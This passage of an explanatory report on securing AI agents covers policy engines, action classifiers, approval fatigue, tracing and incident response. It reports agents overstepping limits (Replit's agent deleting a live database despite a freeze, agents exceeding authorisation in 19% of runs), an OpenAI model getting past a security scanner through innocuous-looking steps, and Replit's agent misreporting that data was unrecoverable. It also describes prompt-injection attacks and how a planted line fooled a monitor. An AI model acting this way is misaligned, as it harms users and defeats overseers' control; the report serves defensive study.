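When Zhang and colleagues tested CaMeL, almost no attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 18% to 31% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks and none of the AgentDyn tasks. These scores are weak evidence about the original CaMeL because they had adapted it to fit their own test system. An agent that completes no tasks also gives attackers little to exploit, so the few successful attacks don't show much about the labels. Their comparison didn't include FIDES.

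### What holds whatever the model does

Each of these designs gives some assurance that doesn't depend on the agent's model resisting an attack, provided that every call passes through the check:

| Design | What holds even if an attacker controls the agent's model | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Calls outside the current policy don't run, and the policy can't widen without approval | A good first policy and careful approvals |
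| AgentSpec | A call that meets a rule's conditions gets the response in the rule | Rules that cover every harmful event |
| ActGov | The fixed rules apply to every recorded fact about a call | Correct facts, some of which come from a model |
| Agent-C | No call runs if it has already broken the written rules | Correct rules, and data that doesn't change during the check |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Data doesn't go where its label forbids | Correct labels and flow rules |

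The items in the last column are easy to forget when a product advertises "deterministic" security. A rule with a limit of $2,000 instead of $200 will allow the $900 refund every time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies. It also warns that malicious tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. Progent's solver detects any such change, but this prevents the loosening only if the person or program that approves changes refuses it.

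### Can rules cover open-ended tasks?

If every permitted call needs a rule, an agent that works out its own steps may become safe only by becoming much less useful. The results from Zhang and colleagues give this objection considerable support. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model, they found:

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeding | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeding |
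|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

Progent blocked few of the agent's tasks on AgentDojo but most of them on the more open-ended AgentDyn. The agent completed many more AgentDyn tasks with ActGov, whose rules GPT-5.5 had drafted and revised over ten rounds with human review. With only five rounds, less training data and no human review, the completion rate was 53% when DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the rules and about 30% when either of two weaker rule-writers did.

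ActGov's rules also worked poorly outside the benchmark they were developed on. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the agent completed only 10% of AgentDyn tasks. With rules developed on AgentDyn, it completed 22% of AgentDojo tasks. No attacks succeeded in either case, but blocking nearly everything would have had the same effect. Some of the 19 published rules are very specific. One stops the agent from checking a bank balance after a payment unless the user's task calls for it.

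Even the 60% may be optimistic for new tasks. Zhang and colleagues paired each user task in the benchmark with an attack, then split the pairs into training and test sets, so the same user task may have appeared in both sets with different attacks.

Having a model write the rules reduces the labour but can leave gaps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for agents that control robots. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated a shop's policy document into formal rules that performed exactly as well as the handwritten ones on the ordinary retail tasks. The document already set out what the shop allowed, so the model only had to restate it. This suggests that deciding what an agent should be allowed to do is harder than writing that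 decision in a formal language.

A support desk is much closer to that shop than to an open-ended assistant. It probably already has written rules about who can receive a refund and how much staff may approve. The company can let the agent search help pages and draft replies freely, and apply strict rules only to customer records, refunds and outgoing email. An assistant told to "do whatever this email asks" is harder to protect this way, because its next legitimate action may be one that nobody has considered.

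Strict refund rules still leave some decisions open. The policy can limit a refund to $200 and require that it go only to the ticket's owner, but it can't determine whether the parcel arrived.

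## Can a model or a person decide when a fixed rule cannot?

An employee could check the courier's delivery photo, look at the customer's earlier claims and decide whether to believe the parcel is missing. A language model can weigh the same evidence, though either may be wrong.

Other cases depend on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. A rule can allow or forbid deletion, but it can't determine which branches the user meant.

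A series of routine steps can also cause harm. The support agent might look up an account, copy the details into a ticket and then use that ticket as an example on a public help page, exposing the customer's details. A security automaton can block this sequence if someone has described it in advance, but nobody can list every harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

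*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was similar whether or not the extra action was directly harmful. Longer reasoning made no significant difference overall.

### What each check receives

Claude Code's auto mode uses classifiers at two points. An input classifier scans each tool result, such as a web page or a file, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software adds a warning but still passes the text on. An output classifier then examines the action the agent proposes, which does not run until the classifier returns a decision.

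Many actions never reach the output classifier because fixed rules allow the agent to read files and edit those inside the project. For the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, a model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it evaluates the action again, this time writing out its reasoning.

The output classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Leaving out the results keeps injected text away from the classifier, and leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action. But if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. When Anthropic tried giving the classifier the explanations and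 results too, it did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This design would not help much with the missing parcel, because the delivery record reaches the agent as a tool result. The company could use ordinary software to fetch the record from the courier and give it directly to the classifier, without the customer's account of events.

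Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that considers the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effect of an action. This agent reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person. According to OpenAI's documentation, these include connections that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Anything the sandbox allows runs without review.

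A check on individual requests can still miss a harmful sequence of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During internal use, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

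After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that checks the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

| Check | What it receives | Does the action wait? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's input classifier | Each tool result | The agent hasn't proposed an action yet | Add a warning |
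| Claude Code's output classifier | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Yes | Allow or block |
| Codex's Auto-review | The proposed action, the user's intent, the surroundings and the security policy | Yes, for requests that need approval | Allow or deny |
| OpenAI's sequence monitor | The whole run so far | OpenAI doesn't specify | Pause the session and alert the user |
| Human approval | Whatever the prompt shows | Yes | Approve or refuse |

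OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model could reach on its machine, but the command timed out and never ran. OpenAI gives no error rates or delays for the monitor, so it isn't clear whether a similar monitor would pause the support agent before the help page went public.

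### How often the classifiers are wrong

More figures exist for the checks on single actions. Those below come from Anthropic's engineering post, from Trębacz and colleagues, and from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which the company published in August:

| Product | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
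| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August | Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety start-up | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | Denied 0.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond the request | Missed 9.7% |
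| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% may be the most useful of these figures because it comes from real mistakes. But it is based on only about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a support manager who approves one large refund has not approved the next one.

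The share of prompt injections missed in Codex rose from 0.7% to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data, although they considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. The 0.9% figure for denied requests may overstate the false-alarm rate, because users sometimes approve harmful actions and some of the denials may have been correct.

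Anthropic also hired a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against those models without auto mode, so the classifiers had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Results on fixed attacks also overstate protection against attackers who adapt to the defence. In a blog response, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims.

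An agent that tries again after a refusal also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If a classifier misses 10% of harmful actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

Real mistakes are probably not independent, since a classifier that recognises an action once may well recognise a reworded version. Both companies limit retries anyway. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex ends the run after repeated denials.

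### Ten harmful actions among 10,000

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 harmful actions and blocks about 100 harmless ones:

$$0.90 \times 10 = 9 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 9{,}990 \approx 100$$

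Only about one block in twelve is correct. Anthropic's figures for its two stages give the following results for the same 10,000 actions, taking the miss rates from the 52 real cases:

| Detector | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Claude Code's quick first stage | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
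| Claude Code's two stages together | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The second stage prevents about 800 false alarms and lets through one more harmful action. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the actions do. The trade seems reasonable for a coding agent that can usually find another way to finish its task. If the extra harmful action could be an email with the whole customer file attached, the company should block that email with a fixed rule and not rely on either stage.

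How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent is told why an action was blocked and usually finds an alternative. At a support desk, a false alarm could leave an honest customer waiting for a refund. If the company instead sends every flagged action to a person, that person has to review about 109 actions to find 9 harmful ones.

### Should the agent's purpose decide what it may do?

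Many security vendors want to compare each action with the purpose of the task. Under this approach, called intent-based authorization, an action must fit both that purpose and the agent's permissions. According to an article in The Hacker News promoting a Token Security product, fixed permissions don't catch misuse of the access they grant, and two agents with similar access can pose very different risks depending on what each is trying to do.

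Sinha and Zaharia, in *Permission isn't purpose*, a post on the website of the data company Databricks, give a worked example using a system called Omnigent. Their agent can read tables, post to a dashboard and grant people access to tables, because its various jobs require all three. A user asks it to check the quality of a customer table and post a summary. A note planted in the table tells the agent to give an outsider access. The agent has permission to do this, so without a declared purpose the attack succeeds. Once a person has approved the purpose of running the check and posting a summary, Omnigent handles the calls differently:

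| Action | Within the agent's permissions? | Decision under the declared purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer table | Yes | Allow |
| Post the summary to the dashboard | Yes | Ask a person |
| Give the outsider access to the table | Yes | Deny |

In this design, a fixed rule stops the attack. The agent drafts the rules from a description of the task, a person approves them, and the agent can't loosen them afterwards. The agent and the person therefore make their judgements before the agent reads the planted note. The demonstration covers one attack and gives no error rates. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that a declared purpose limits which actions run but not what data flows through the allowed actions.

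Other products judge intent while the agent works. softwareanalyst describes one from Apono that requires the agent to declare what it intends to do before it receives access. Software then assesses the declaration and asks a person about risky requests. The component that analyses intent is itself an agent, so it has some of the unpredictability it is supposed to control.

Critics prefer rules with predictable results. Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* argues that an agent should never approve its own actions and that a separate layer of clear rules should allow or deny them. softwareanalyst reports that some vendors deliberately stay with such rules because they worry that false alarms will make people distrust the system and missed attacks will give a false sense of security.

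Much of the dispute depends on how precisely a model can work out what a task requires. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) tested three models on 55 synthetic tasks. The models identified the general type of task 73% to 85% of the time, but got the exact limits on resources right only 18% to 58% of the time. For the support agent, identifying the type means recognising that a ticket is about a refund, while getting the limits right means working out that the agent may refund one particular order, up to $40. Because of these errors, the system treats the models' answers as advice.

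A check can work well once it has the right intent. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which an agent made corrupted tool calls in 17 of 110 attacked tasks, and the check blocked all 17. It also let the agent complete 48 of 50 harmless tasks. In a separate measurement, half of the decisions took 64 milliseconds or less, and 95% took 242 milliseconds or less. But the test supplied the correct intent, and these times leave out the extra model call needed to extract it.

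*Beyond OAuth* (2026) combines a model with fixed rules. The model turns the task into code, and software derives exact rules from that code, such as the permitted recipient and amount of a transfer. The system blocked all 634 adversarial calls in its test. With refined versions of the tasks, it also allowed all 100 legitimate runs without asking the user anything. It blocks any call without a matching rule by default, so a mistake in the code usually leads to an extra question for the user and only rarely to a harmful call.

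The critics' case is stronger when a model's judgement could give an agent more access than when the model can only refuse. For example, the support desk could keep its fixed limits and let a model hold a suspicious $190 refund that the rules would allow. An honest customer would have to wait if the model held the refund by mistake, but if it wrongly let the refund through, the company would lose no more than the rules already permitted.

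### Approval fatigue

Someone still has to decide whether to approve the refund that the model held. People often make such decisions poorly when they have to make them all day. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to the August post. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of 10,000 actions if 10 were harmful.

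An experiment that Anthropic paid for gives better evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

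The testers refused just six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so routine human approval added almost nothing to what the classifier stopped.

The comparison probably flatters auto mode. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose from a mistake. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He would rather find ways to run agents without data or tools that could do harm.

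Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a short script can look routine whatever the script contains.

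*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a system that asks for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. The second nominally has more human oversight, but a harmful request is more likely to get through because the reviewer has stopped reading. Attackers could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or give them harmless-looking summaries.

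People can also supervise an agent without approving every step. The same report cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. This kind of supervision works only for mistakes the user can still correct.

### Which actions should wait for a person

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. They also recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person approves it. In their scenario with the patching agent, this could have saved the firewall logs, as long as the insider who asked for the deletion wasn't also the approver. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends that reviewers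 not benefit from the actions they approve.

Some companies already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories compiled for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each call himself when he changes live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people. These are a vendor's success stories, so they illustrate the practice but don't measure how well it works.

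Auto-review can save a lot of time by handling requests that a person would otherwise have to approve. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval, which would take three hours at 15 seconds each. Auto-review denied seven of the 720. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

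The company could let the support agent issue small refunds within the fixed limits and require approval for anything over $200. To help the reviewer decide, the approval prompt should briefly state that the courier has a signature for the parcel and that this is the customer's third claim this month, which is more useful than a line of code with an order number and an amount. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action.

 

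*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns against software that learns from past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. If a reviewer approves 50 refunds in a row without reading them, the software might stop requesting approval.

People may pay more attention when they review a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Some of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users are reading it. A plan can also reveal a harmful sequence that no single permission request would show, such as copying account details into a ticket and then publishing the ticket.

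*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved. Software should therefore tie each approval to the exact amount, recipient and order, and ask again if any of them changes. If nobody answers, the refund should stay on hold.

A company can also test whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes planting test cases among the real requests, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. If a reviewer approves a planted $900 refund to a stranger's card, the company can give that person a break, a different task or more training before a real request like it arrives.

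## What can tracing achieve after an action?

If a tired reviewer approves a $900 refund to a stranger's card, the money will probably be gone before anyone reads the log. Staff can still use the log to find out who asked for the refund, what the agent had read and which checks passed, and then stop similar refunds.

### The trace of one ticket

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start and end time, and whatever details the developer attaches. A span usually carries the ID of its parent, the span that started it, so software can assemble all the spans from one task into a tree, called a trace.

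Suppose the support agent can look up any account but can email only the ticket owner's registered address. Customer 208 files a ticket telling the agent to send him customer 311's details and refund him $900. The trace might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `invoke_agent support-agent` | User: customer 208. Ticket: 4471 |
| 2 | 1 | `chat` | Model receives the ticket text and requests account 311 |
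| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool lookup_account` | Argument: account 311. Policy: allow. Result: name, address, orders |
| 4 | 1 | `chat` | Model receives the account record and requests an email |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool send_email` | Recipient: customer 208. Policy: allow. Result: accepted |
| 6 | 5 | Mail service sends the message | Message ID, recipient, time |
| 7 | 1 | `chat` | Model requests a refund |
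| 8 | 1 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | Amount: $900. Policy: block, over $200. Result: not run |

The refund rule worked, but customer 311's details are in a stranger's inbox. A search for runs in which the agent opened an account other than the user's would identify this run by its span 3.

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming a model call after the operation and the model. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, later versions added conventions for MCP (1.39), a span for retrieving documents (1.40), and a requirement that a tool span's name include the tool (1.41). Staff can therefore distinguish a refund from an account lookup by the span's name alone.

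The conventions aren't finished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still marked "Development", and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. Names can change between versions, as when `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`. A detection rule that searches for an old name may stop matching anything after an update.

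Among monitoring products, Honeycomb requires every agent span to carry a conversation ID and the agent's name, while Axiom asks for them only "when available". Honeycomb's list of operation types has no entry for policy decisions, so a company that wants to record them has to add its own field or span.

### Joining the trace to other records

The application can send the trace ID and its current span ID with each request. If the mail service logs both, its record joins the tree as span 6. The identity system can also help link records. The authorization server logs each token's ID with the customer and agent it issued the token for, and the account service logs that ID when the agent presents the token. Staff who start from customer 311's complaint can then follow the token back to ticket 4471.

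If a service doesn't keep these IDs, staff have to match records by time and account number, which becomes unreliable when an agent handles many tickets at once. In Honeycomb's guide, when one agent hands work to another, the calling agent records the handover and the called agent records its own work under its own name. An agent with no name appears as "Unknown".

The application's trace and the service's own record can disagree. If the refund service pays $190 but loses its connection before replying, the application records a failed call, while the payment ledger shows that the money left. The ledger is better evidence of the payment, but the trace better explains why the agent requested it.

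An application's account can also leave out a lot of detail. Sysdig, a security vendor, captured a coding-agent session in which the agent ran five shell commands in 10 seconds. The developer saw one response, while the operating system recorded 64 program launches and several outgoing connections.

System records may not show whether a person or an agent ran a command. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company gave hundreds of its developers a coding agent, then realised it had no record of what the agent did. The company wrote a 280-line script that runs on every tool call and sends the details to a central store. Staff can now search for machines where an agent read a particular type of key file last week.

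### From alert to repair

After customer 311's details have gone out, the response might proceed as follows:

| Step | In the support case | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The spans and service logs reach a central store | Nothing by itself |
| Detect | A rule notices that the agent opened account 311 for customer 208 | Nothing by itself |
| Alert | An engineer on duty receives the trace | Nothing by itself |
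| Investigate | Staff look for other tickets with similar instructions | Repeats, once someone changes a rule or permission |
| Revoke access | The authorization server cancels the agent's tokens and issues no more | Further calls to services that honour the revocation |
| Stop the agent | Staff end the run and clear its queue | Further actions by that run |
| Restore or compensate | Staff repair what they can and contact customer 311 | Some of the later consequences |

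None of these steps prevents the email in span 5, because OpenTelemetry software normally sends a span when the operation ends, after the mail service has accepted the message.

Staff shouldn't wait for the full investigation before cutting off access. If they suspect a leak, they can suspend the agent for ten minutes while they read the trace, though this delays some replies. They generally need to both stop the agent and revoke its access, because a copied token may still work elsewhere after the run ends, and an agent that loses its token may continue with tools that don't need it.

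Ending the session may also leave something running. Elastic describes a Claude Code session on a Mac that reached an address published through a tunnel, exposed a local service to the outside and set up a LaunchAgent, a background job that macOS can start automatically. Each step looked like an ordinary program, file or network event. Closing Claude Code wouldn't necessarily remove that job, so responders need the trace to find everything the agent set up.

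Repair depends on what the agent did. If it overwrote 300 delivery addresses, staff could restore last night's backup, but they would lose every legitimate change since then. With a trace of the agent's writes, they can restore only those 300 addresses. If the agent cancelled an order, the company can compensate by placing a new one and paying for faster delivery.

Nothing comparable works for customer 311's details. The company can ask the recipient to delete the email, but can't check whether he kept another copy. But the trace shows exactly which details went out, so the company can warn customer 311 about the relevant risks.

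### Finding harmful sequences in recorded runs

The detection step depends on rules that can pick out a leak from thousands of ordinary tickets. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested such rules on runs that other researchers had recorded. It fed the tool calls from those runs to MonPoly, an existing program that checks a series of events against rules about their order, timing and data.

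They wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The rule for destructive actions is

$$\Box\,\forall a\,\bigl(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\bigr)$$

Here □ means "at every point in the run" and ⧫ means "at some point up to now". The rules fired this often:

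| Recorded runs | Share in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| 123 AgentDojo runs without an attack | 29.3% |
| 483 STAC attacks, in which harmless-looking calls lead up to a harmful one | 71.8% |
| 301 unsafe records from R-Judge, where the harm is often in the text itself | 23.6% |
| 270 safe records from R-Judge | 16.3% |

The rules raise too many false alarms to block actions safely, and the researchers suggest using them to select runs for human review. Even that could be too much work. If 10 of 10,000 runs contained successful attacks, the rules would find about seven of them and also flag about 2,930 harmless runs. Reviewing every flagged run at two minutes each would take nearly 100 hours.

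Missing data explains much of the problem. No AgentDojo run contains an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone. Every risky action therefore breaks a rule, and a list of keywords would have flagged the same runs. In the banking tasks, where moving money is part of the job, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

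Logs can contain approvals if the agent asks for them. In τ-bench, whose policies require confirmation before the agent changes anything, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs include a user's permission before such a change. But τ-bench contains no attacks. The three attack datasets have no real timestamps, so the researchers could test time-based rules, such as "consent within the last 24 hours", only on logs they had written themselves.

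They propose twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after and trust domain (roughly, whether the data came from somewhere reliable). For the email in span 5, the source and trust-domain fields could show that the request originated in a customer's ticket.

### A rule that one planted line can defeat

Richer data helped in the banking tasks. A narrower rule flags a transfer only if the recipient hasn't appeared in earlier account data:

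$$\Box\,\forall p\,\bigl(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{known\_payee}(p)\bigr)$$

Compared with flagging every unapproved transfer, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs with GPT-4o, though false alarms also fell when the researchers pooled runs from many models.

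They then attacked the rule by adding to each flagged run one line that named the attacker's account in the format of a real account entry. In 94% of the 403 runs, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee and stopped flagging the transfer. The same attack worked in 99% of 203 runs with a similar rule about email recipients.

The repaired rule counted a payee as known only if a lookup issued by the agent had returned it. None of the planted lines then worked, and the rule caught exactly as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms. An attacker who controls the account service could still get around it. The weak and repaired rules behave identically on runs without planted lines, so a company that tests only ordinary traces wouldn't discover the weakness.

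A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, with a median lead of one tool call. Some of those early warnings may have flagged legitimate parts of the user's task, given how often the rules fired on harmless runs. To use that lead, a monitor would have to read the trace as it grows and be able to pause the agent, which would make it a form of runtime enforcement.

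### Project Quarry and DefenseClaw

Cisco's Project Quarry aims to find such sequences in agents' activity. *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes it as detecting suspicious chains of operations that raise no alarm individually. The title refers to an agent that ran permitted commands and ended up inside someone else's infrastructure, which a rule about single commands would have little chance of catching. A buyer would still need to find out how often Quarry flags ordinary work, since such false alarms made the general rules in the offline study impractical.

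DefenseClaw, a separate Cisco tool, combines tracing with enforcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it sends tool calls, prompts, responses and policy decisions to Splunk, a system for searching logs, where software looks for abnormal sequences. Cisco's *Tuning* describes an "observe" mode that records alerts but doesn't enforce blocks. A company can use this mode to see how often a rule would interrupt honest customers before turning on enforcement.

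### When the log is incomplete or false

A tool leaves no span if the developer forgot to connect it to the tracing software. Comparing the traces with the service's log can reveal the missing calls. If the mail service lists 40 messages from the agent and the traces contain 38, two were sent without being traced.

An attacker may also change the log. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) advises companies to check that AU-9, NIST's control for protecting audit information, covers logs generated by AI systems. At a minimum, the agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete its own records. The company can send each entry to a separate system straight away and link the entries with hashes:

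$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

H is a function that produces a short fingerprint, and e is the new entry. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else. The chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the application wrote it, or one that never reached the log.

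Write access to the log therefore needs protection too. Cisco's *Splunk app* explains that DefenseClaw keeps its token for sending events to Splunk in a file in the user's home directory. If a hijacked agent can read that file, it could send Splunk false events.

A complete and genuine log may still look normal. The email in span 5 came from the real agent, with a valid token, to an address the policy allowed. Detection based on unusual behaviour can miss harmful actions and flag harmless ones. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* found that some of what coding agents do on Windows machines is indistinguishable from ordinary activity, while other actions resemble an intruder's. An agent that triggers an alert may only be trying another way to fix a failed installation.

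### Private data and too many events

Tracing can spread the data it is supposed to protect. Span 3 copies customer 311's name, address and orders into the log, which engineers without access to the customer table may be able to read. The company could log only the account number, since the account service still has the record. The ticket's text is harder to leave out because it contains the attacker's instructions, so it belongs in a separate store with tighter access and a deletion date.

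The volume of trace data is another problem. Elastic's script recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines after its May rollout, or almost 12,000 per machine. An earlier version of the OpenTelemetry conventions recorded each message in a conversation as a separate event, which Greptime says made long conversations painful to search. Keeping only the calls that change something would save space but drop the account lookup in span 3, which is the clearest sign of the leak.

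Alerts can pile up in the same way. At a Cisco conference in February 2026, network security tools raised 179 incidents, and Cisco reports that an AI agent correctly dismissed 176 of them as false positives. These were general network alerts, but agent traces could easily produce a similar share of false positives. An agent that reviews traces reads text that attackers wrote, so it too needs protection from prompt injection.

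### What staff can learn from old traces

When customer 311 complains, the company can use the trace to establish that customer 208's ticket caused the leak and that no employee opened the account. The trace can also show who weakened a safeguard. Cisco's *Glossary* explains that when an operator installs a component that DefenseClaw would otherwise block, the software records the override and requires a reason.

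Traces are particularly useful for finding failures that nobody thought to write a rule about. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 traces and found four recurring problems. Models acted before checking the facts, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, were misled by irrelevant data, and broke down under heavy workloads, for example by repeating themselves or sending malformed tool calls. A support agent that replaces missing items might fail to find order 5512 and refund order 5521 instead. No attacker is involved, and the refund could satisfy every limit on amount and recipient. Once staff find a few such cases in the traces, they can add a rule that the order number must match the customer's request.

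They can then replay last month's traces against the new rule, much as the offline study did, and count how many legitimate refunds it would have blocked. If customers often mistype their order numbers, the company will discover this before the rule starts rejecting their requests. The replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so staff still need to watch the agent once the rule is on.

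## In recent incidents, which layer could have prevented the harm?

A company can replay its own traces against a new rule, but nobody can rerun another company's incident with a different control in place. The best substitute is to ask the same questions of each published account: what happened, which controls were present, when someone noticed, and which layer could have stopped the harm earliest. The last answer is always an inference, because it assumes that everything else would have gone the same way, and an agent that is blocked often tries something else.

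The answer also depends on whose controls count. Most of these incidents harmed an outside organisation or person who had their own controls. A layer counts here if either the agent's operator or the owner of the affected system could realistically have used it.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, he confirmed the deletion by questioning the agent, which told him the data couldn't be restored. This was wrong, and he recovered the data with a rollback.

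The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make restoring a backup easier and add a mode for planning without changing anything.

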